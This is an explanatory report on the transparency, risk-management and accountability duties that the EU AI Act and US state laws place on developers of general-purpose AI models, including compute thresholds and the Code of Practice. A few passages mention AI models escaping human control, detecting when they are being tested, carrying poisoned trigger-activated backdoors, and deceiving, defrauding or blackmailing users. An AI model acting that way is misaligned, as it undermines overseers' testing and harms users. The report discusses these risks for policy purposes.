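# Accountability, Risk Management and Transparency Duties for High-Capability AI Models

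## What do transparency, risk management and accountability mean in AI law?

Transparency, risk management and accountability are three kinds of legal duty that the European Union and several American states have placed, since 2025, on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The most detailed set is in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence that has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These are models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that can do many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. EU law uses the word "provider" for a company that develops such a model and markets it under its own name, while American statutes use "developer".

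All providers of general-purpose models have duties under the Act, but providers of the most capable models have more because their models may carry "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a danger that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives two examples of such models, one that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and one that acts autonomously and escapes human control.

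### One test result, three duties

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. A transparency duty requires the company to disclose this result to a regulator, its business customers or the public, but disclosure leaves the model unchanged. A risk-management duty requires the company to reduce the danger. It might train the model to refuse such requests, screen what users ask, restrict access or hold back the release, and it must then decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. An accountability duty requires the company to explain what it found, what it did and why it thought that was enough, to a body that can punish it if the explanation is inadequate.

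Laws tend to combine these duties because a company can meet one without meeting the others. If a law required only disclosure, a company could publish the alarming result, release the model unchanged, and still comply. A company that fixed the problem but told nobody would benefit the public, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that had fixed nothing. Regulators need to see a risk assessment to judge it, and a published safety plan has little force unless someone can act when the company departs from it.

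The AI Act groups its duties by type of model, so transparency, risk management and accountability duties can appear in the same article. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models at large and is mostly about transparency. It requires technical documentation, a public summary of the training content and a copyright policy. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk and is mostly about risk management. Providers must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. They must also report serious incidents, which is a duty to disclose.

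### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is the hardest of the three terms to define. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a much narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it has done. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

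Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of a penalty, an actor is merely volunteering information. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine, or even be imposed. Because ombudsmen in many countries get results without being able to formally punish anyone, he writes of "consequences" instead of sanctions, and includes bad publicity and a forum's power to block a decision.

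Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* later separated accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable is claiming the virtue, but a statute can create only the mechanism, and whether it has done so depends on the forum and its powers. Under the AI Act, the main forum for general-purpose models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider and question their contents, and the Commission can impose fines.

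Bovens's definition also explains why disclosure alone does not amount to accountability. He calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the facts it needs, but publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. He has similar doubts about accountability to interest groups and the general public, who often lack any power to judge or punish. For example, reporters and researchers may criticize a safety plan on a company's website, and the embarrassment may count as a consequence, but the company can usually decline to answer their questions.

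Risk-management duties also differ from accountability. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and an order to do something in advance, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, is another. Such an order becomes part of an accountability relation once the company has to defend the quality of its testing to someone else. Bovens had public officials and EU bodies in mind, and some of his scheme, such as the chain from ministers to voters, has no counterpart in a private company, but the relation between actor and forum still applies well enough.

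### Who receives the information, and when

The AI Act's transparency duties serve three audiences. Regulators can request a model's technical documentation. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, receive information about what the model can and cannot do, so that they can use it properly and meet their own legal obligations. The public receives a summary of the training content and may also see summaries of some safety documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act, commit to publishing these safety summaries "as necessary".

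The three audiences can use what they learn in very different ways. The AI Office can open a case, a downstream company can adapt its product or choose another supplier, and a member of the public can mostly just complain or switch providers. The regulator can also get information without the provider's help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel through which downstream companies can report a model's provider.

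Duties differ in timing as well as audience. Some apply before release, when a company can still change or withhold the model, and others apply after harm has occurred. For example, signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report justifying a model's release before they put it on the market. Incident reports come afterwards. Bovens regards accountability as retrospective by nature, but he adds that people who expect to answer for their conduct adjust it beforehand, so a penalty after the event can also work as prevention.

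The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the European Commission interprets several duties for models as starting during development. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Companies plan their computing long in advance, so they may have to do this before training ends. The duty to assess systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development. The reason for starting early is clearest for models whose parameters anyone can download. Once a provider has released such a model, others can remove its safeguards, and the provider has few ways left to reduce the danger.

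### Models and the products built on them

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. The distinction appears in recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 97*). A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In 2023, for instance, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the system through which people used it.

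The rules for an AI system depend on how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices, such as social scoring, down to uses with little or no risk. Just below the bans are "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the use, because the provider cannot know what all its customers will build. A company that makes a model and sells its own chatbot built on it has to follow both sets of rules. If another company builds the product, the model's provider has to give that company the information it needs to comply.

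The boundary between model and system is less clear than recital 97 suggests. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually searched laws, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting in both figures. Many of the model definitions described a model only by its place in a system. The EU Act defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining a model. Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, "model" should mean the trained parameters and the architecture, and "system" should mean the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

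Where the line between model and system falls can decide who owes a duty. In the pathogen example, a company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests has changed the model itself, so the refusals remain wherever the model is used, unless someone trains them out. If the company instead puts a filter in its own chat application, another firm that builds on the same model may get no filter at all. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, a separate filter would seem to belong to the system. The Commission acknowledged the difficulty while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, and said that which measures belong at which layer was an important question.

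Sun and colleagues discuss two disputes that bear on whether legal duties should apply to an AI model or to the services built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the application had led the model to produce it. In Italy, the data protection authority barred ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, where a remedy applied only to the service could not remove it. Neither case arose under the AI Act, but the Italian one gives some support to placing duties on the model itself.

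### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules for general-purpose models were a late addition. The European Commission presented its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

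The Council and the European Parliament, which had to agree on the law, responded differently. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed rules for general-purpose AI systems. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed rules for "foundation models" (a near-synonym for general-purpose models) that would apply before anyone built the models into a system. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself.

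Spain, then chairing the Council, circulated a compromise on 28 November 2023 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed limited duties for all general-purpose models, further duties for models with systemic risk, and supervision of both by the AI Office. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments' pressure. That is fair on the main point, because the duties are binding, but codes kept a smaller role as a way for providers to show that they meet those duties.

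The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the relation between provider and forum was incomplete in Bovens's terms, although a company that expected later enforcement had some reason to comply in the meantime.

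The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

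The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55. It altered only one paragraph in the chapter on these models, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union through a formal act. The legislators considered such an act unnecessary because following a code creates no legal presumption of compliance. The Omnibus also refined the AI Office's authority over AI systems, so that in most cases it now supervises both the model and the product when companies in the same group make them.

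EU law therefore applies to the makers of models before it applies to many of the businesses that use them. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can already expect documentation from the model's provider. That documentation should help the firm follow the rules for high-risk systems, but those rules will not apply until December 2027.

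## Why do the laws put these duties on the developers of models?

The argument for placing these duties on developers has four premises, even though a developer is rarely the person who misuses the model and another company may well sell the finished product. Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Other people bear much of the harm when a model goes wrong. A flaw in the model spreads to every product built on it. And the developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than the many businesses and people who later use the model.

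The AI Act's recitals, published by the European Commission, give part of the reason. *Recital 101* says providers have "a particular role and responsibility" because other companies build on their models and need to understand them. *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. Its examples include weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. The duties in Article 55 follow from these risks and, under *Recital 114*, apply whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product. *Recital 115*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats incident reporting as a fallback for when prevention fails.

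The recitals mostly assert the provider's responsibility. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller argument. It came out of a study of how the state should govern the technology, which Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to lead in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. The report endorses no particular bill but recommends an approach of "trust but verify".

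### What developers know

Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier AI companies have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. This is hard to dispute for the period before release, when the developer picks the data, runs the tests and sees which safeguards fail. The developer also knows early that a powerful model is coming, because training takes considerable planning, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes.

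Outsiders see much less than developers do. The California report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. They averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for their models' effects after release. Because the index measures disclosure, the 15% could mean that developers kept quiet about these effects or that they didn't know much about them.

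Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil to show what can happen when a company holds the evidence about the dangers of its own product. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about the link between smoking and disease, while privately funding research that supported it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies. The analogy is also loose because the tobacco companies had a fairly solid finding to hide, while an AI developer may have only an ambiguous test result.

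The main weakness of the premise that developers know their models best is that their knowledge is incomplete. The European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges that a model's full capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. The California report calls current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" and warns that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the danger. A hospital that uses a model every day will learn about mistakes that the developer never sees. This is a reason to make developers keep monitoring after release and to let other people report problems. The California report recommends combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

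A developer can also choose not to test its model for dangerous properties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if legal duties began only when a company found such a property, the company would have a reason not to investigate. A duty to test removes that reason, at least in principle.

### Who bears the harm

Companies already have some reason to make their products safe. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the example of food processors, who won't stay in business long if their food is known to make people ill. But they argue that companies' interests only partly overlap with society's, and that regulation is for the cases where they differ. With AI, the difference can be large. If a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, the developer may not lose business, because that customer got what they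 wanted and the victims may never have used the product. The California report also argues that a person can wear a seat belt or give up smoking, but cannot individually opt out of AI's effects on society.

Commercial incentives can distort developers' safety decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in July 2025 that almost no frontier company had defined how much risk it would accept, which left the decision until launch, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further and accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises or finding ways around them over the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so this is a critic's account, but the behaviour it describes is what one would expect if safety costs a company money and mostly benefits people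 outside it.

The argument for these duties is strongest for rare and severe harm to third parties, and much weaker for everyday errors. If a model writes bad code, paying customers complain and leave, so the developer has plenty of reason to fix the problem without a special law.

### How far a flaw spreads

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an attack in which someone plants malicious text in a model's training data, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Every product built on that model would carry the same hidden fault, and the businesses using the model would have little chance of finding the fault. The same would be true of a tendency to deceive, if a model acquired one in training. They argue that rules for users make little sense when the danger is that the model will defraud or blackmail those users.

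But a model's safety also depends on its surroundings, which Bommasani and colleagues illustrate by comparing a knife with a knife on a playground. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves doubt that safety is usually a property of the model, because developers now combine several models with tools and other software. The Code of Practice takes some account of this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. So the premise holds for a trigger planted in training, but it is of little use when a clinic connects a sound model to the wrong patient records.

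### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Refusals trained into a model stay with it wherever it is used, so the developer can do once what every downstream company would otherwise have to do for itself. Developers are also easier to supervise because there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce its systems. Caputo (2025) describes a similar rationale for focusing on large training runs, which places the burdens on the big companies best able to bear them rather than on users.

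Putting duties only on the businesses downstream can even reduce safety, according to a game-theoretic model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the simplest version, a general-purpose developer brings a technology to safety level β₀, and then a specialist raises it to β₁ for a particular use. They share revenue that is proportional to the final safety level, and each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own contribution:

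- Developer's payoff: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist's payoff: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. Suppose r is 4, the firms split revenue equally and both cost terms are 1. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit of safety. The product reaches level 2 and the developer earns 3. Now a law requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.6 units, and the developer earns 3.2. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. A second rule that makes the developer supply at least one unit restores the original level. (In the full model the firms also bargain over their shares, which this example holds fixed.)

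Laufer and colleagues also ran a numerical example with one developer and three specialists. A minimum standard for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. A standard for the developer alone raised it slightly in all three, and standards for both did best. The example is theoretical and uses no data, and it assumes that safety earns revenue, which is doubtful for the third-party harms that worry lawmakers most. If a developer would have invested nothing in safety anyway, a rule for specialists can't lower safety in this way. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of regulating only one end of the chain. The EU is for now closer to doing that, because it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses.

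### Why the law asks for a plan

Even if developers should carry the duty, lawmakers still have to decide what to require of them, and Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three options. A technology standard specifies the equipment or method a firm must use. A performance standard sets a result, such as the maximum amount of a chemical that workers may be exposed to, and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation requires the firm to make a plan, identify hazards, choose its own controls, check that they work and correct them when they don't. The law sets criteria for the plan but doesn't dictate its contents.

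Meat inspection is their clearest example. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to map its process, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. The department doesn't approve the resulting plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the records and take samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated meat.

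Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense when regulators can't easily measure the outcome and the regulated firms vary. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because a regulator can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened the way it can measure smoke from a chimney, and capability tests are a rough substitute. It less obviously meets the second, since there are only a few frontier developers and their products are fairly similar. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variation, and AI changes fast. A technical rule written in early 2024 would probably have concentrated on a model's initial training. That September, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to later reinforcement learning and to extra computation while answering.

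Lawmakers can write specific rules when a standard is settled. California's building code, for example, limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and the California report credits such rules to long trial and error. Nobody can yet write a comparably specific rule for frontier model safety, so the Code of Practice has each signatory write its own safety framework. In it, the signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk, describes the safeguards it will need at each level of danger, and estimates when its models will reach the next level.

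This leaves a lot of discretion with the company. The Code lets companies update their frameworks, although they must record how and why. CSET therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it argues that a company can't loosen its criteria just before a launch because it must set them in advance. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms have the knowledge to plan well but may lack the motive, and are unlikely to carry out costly plans unless regulators can make them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for instance, required firms to write reduction plans but not to follow them. The Code requires signatories to implement their plans as well. ARI complains that American law nowhere requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Whether self-written plans change what companies do is an empirical question, and Coglianese cautions in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving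 Private-Sector Environmental Performance* that they don't always bring significant change.

Governments could instead approve each model before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that a one-time certificate would have to anticipate every tool and setting the model might later encounter, including tools that don't exist yet, and calls for continuous safety management. Governments could also decide case by case, but developers can't easily plan if they haven't seen the criteria. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified.

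### Acting before the evidence is in

Some of the harms that these laws address have never happened, so lawmakers must choose between acting early and waiting for better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term they borrow from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities jump.

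They reply that policy can draw on simulations and historical cases as well as observed harm. The damage from a nuclear weapon, for example, can be predicted without watching one explode. One of their historical cases is the Morris worm of 1988, a program that compromised 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had pointed out the kinds of weaknesses it exploited long before, but by the time the internet became commercial, many were part of its basic design and hard to remove. The choice of cases favours early action, because early regulation did not prove to be a mistake in any of the six the report discusses: the internet, tobacco, oil, pesticides, building codes and seat belts.

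Their better reply is that some duties produce the missing evidence. If developers must test models, disclose results and report incidents, lawmakers will know more in two years than they do today. People who want to wait for evidence should support collecting it, and developers hold much of it. This argument is much weaker for a duty to withhold a model, which could cause large losses if the danger turns out to be imaginary. For that duty, the report's advice to look at "marginal risk" is more useful. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine.

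The Code of Practice appeals to both precaution and proportionality. Precaution applies particularly when scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and signatories should then consider where research and adoption seem to be heading. Proportionality means that the depth of assessment and paperwork should match the size of the risk. The two principles can conflict, because a company can't easily match its effort to a risk that nobody can yet estimate. The Code leaves much of that judgement to the company, subject to review by the AI Office.

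The case for waiting has lost some support. By 2026 even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was calling cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from frontier models "very much real". It doubted that existing government institutions could evaluate them, but did not see that as a reason to do nothing.

### Regulating uses instead

During the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy pressed the main rival view, that the law should govern how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. Howard wanted rules for high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. AI-Radar, a technology site, adds that copying a released model costs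 almost nothing, so controls on models may burden law-abiding companies while others evade the controls.

The point about copying is correct, but it is also a reason to act before release, while there is only one copy to fix. A law that regulates uses also has to name them. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris said that nobody could count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT. He compared regulating them one at a time to "whac-a-mole".

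Use-based rules aren't necessarily lighter than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. They argue that because the bill counted small decisions that feed into larger ones, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment of the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. HB 1709 was a broad bill, and a narrower one would avoid this problem. But even with its exemption for small businesses, it would have covered employers, banks and insurers across Texas, while a rule for frontier developers would cover perhaps a dozen companies.

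Few people who favor rules for models want only those rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, recommends tailored rules for frontier systems to complement regulation of particular uses. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for looking at the whole chain of risk behind a use, including the human and institutional checks that limit harm. This is the most persuasive part of the case for regulating uses, because a developer can't tell a hospital how to organize its wards.

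### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that the duties belong with developers, but think the law should attach them to the company rather than to a particular model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They argue that a law written around models would miss some risks, such as a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or several weaker models that together do something dangerous. Under a company-wide law, no one would have to decide whether an updated model is a "new" one, and the company could report at regular intervals on whatever it has found.

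Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to their proposal. The first is that a developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers this would be easy to spot. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well below the limit. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, though they think the leading companies would still need special supervision.

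This company-based approach partly overlaps with the existing laws. The AI Act's duties for systemic risk start with a model, but a signatory's safety framework covers its models together and says who in the company is responsible for which risks. Another company-based proposal, published in Lawfare in 2026, would create an industry body whose rules legally bind all frontier developers. A government supervisor would oversee the body, and appeals would go to the federal courts. The body might bring in technical expertise that governments lack, but critics expect the industry to capture it.

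### Leaving it to the courts

Legislators could also impose no special duties and let injured people sue, but compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing a harm that might kill thousands of people at once. Relying on lawsuits has some advantages, since courts wouldn't have to predict every danger and a developer that expected to pay for harm would have a reason to prevent it. But Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone sometimes gives firms too little incentive, particularly for problems such as pollution. The California report calls litigation "reactive and piecemeal". Lawsuits exposed what the tobacco companies knew and led in 1998 to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years, but only decades after the first strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Special duties can also work alongside liability, since records that a developer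 has to keep may later help a court decide whether it was careful.

### What the duties cost

Arguments about cost rest more on analogy than on measurement. Bommasani and colleagues point out that seat belts did not make cars unaffordable, and reason that incident reporting should cost companies relatively little because they pay only when something goes wrong. They also cite one official estimate, which is that running a mandatory cyber-incident reporting system and reviewing the reports will cost the American government billions of dollars over ten years. That system covers critical infrastructure, so the estimate is of little use for predicting the cost of handling reports from a few AI developers.

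The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, and the Code allows simpler compliance for small firms. For a developer that spends $500 million on a model, a $5 million compliance programme would add 1% to the cost. A startup could not afford the same programme so easily, so Howard's worry about big companies is fair if the rules spread beyond frontier developers.

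Delay may cost more than staff and paperwork. If a duty delays a useful model by several months, the model's users lose too, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that users may capture most of the economic value of frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer also caution that even a rule that achieves its safety goal can cost more than the safety is worth, and this applies to all of these laws.

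## Which models and companies do the laws cover?

Whether the laws cover a developer depends mainly on the compute used to train its models. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The AI Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models in general and an upper tier for those with systemic risk. The American state laws start at a higher level of compute than either tier, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

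### The two tiers of the AI Act

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, without a numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in its July 2025 guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes, so the final version covers fewer models.

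The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather doesn't meet the definition, however much compute was used to train it, while a model trained with less can meet it if it is general enough. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

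The upper tier is also based on capability. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute is evidence of capability rather than the legal test itself, so a provider can dispute the presumption.

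The EU rules cover providers that place a model on the EU market, whether through a download, a cloud service or their own product, wherever they are based. An American company that offers a model to European customers is therefore covered. If a developer has explicitly ruled out use in the EU and another company sells a product containing the model there, the second company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A website that only hosts a model for download does not become its provider.

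### A worked example

Engineers can estimate the compute for training a standard language model from its size and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

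6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10^25) but below California's threshold for frontier models (10^26). Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but training that model would not make the company a frontier developer in California, regardless of its revenue.

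The Commission describes the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need nearly 17 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than the 200-billion-parameter model in the example used. A model with 10 billion parameters would need only 1.7 trillion.

In practice, a provider must count more than the main training run. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, the total includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, even data later discarded, and the compute behind any earlier model the provider started from. Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%. The model in the example would stay above 10^25 even if its estimate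 were cut by 30%, but a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 could fall below that threshold.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might, for example, submit benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones, or use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute.

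The provider has to make the case to the Commission. The systemic-risk duties continue during the review, so the provider gains little by delaying its safety work. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. If the accepted arguments relied on incomplete information, or on facts that later changed, the provider must notify the Commission again.

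All this depends on providers calculating their compute honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have already checked which tier they are in. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he has seen the requests from their side.

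### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can do and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

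Reach and capability are very different reasons for concern. A mediocre model inside a popular office program could spread an error widely even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The European Commission's research centre commissioned a separate study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). For models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

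A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal, but it must give new and detailed reasons each time. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. For a company choosing a model to build on, this list would be the simplest way to check the model's tier.

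### Open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of the lower tier's duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or downstream companies, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that anyone can already inspect such a model. These providers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, since outsiders can learn very little about the training data from a model's parameters.

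For a model to qualify, its provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only research or limits the number of users does not qualify. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, seems not to qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Reasonable safeguards against dangerous uses are acceptable if they don't discriminate between users.

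A provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model in certain ways. Charging businesses for a licence while giving academics one free counts as monetisation, and collecting users' personal data in exchange for access can count too. Selling optional support does not count, as long as the model stays fully usable without it. The exemption is therefore most useful to universities, non-profits and companies that earn money elsewhere.

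The upper tier has no open-source exemption. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model in the example would have every duty even if it released the model as open source, unless the European Commission accepted a rebuttal. The Commission acknowledges that publishing advanced models can help safety research, but the exemption excludes the models for which a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

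### Companies that modify a model

Thousands of businesses fine-tune models (train them a little further on their own data), and the Act would be unworkable if each became a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

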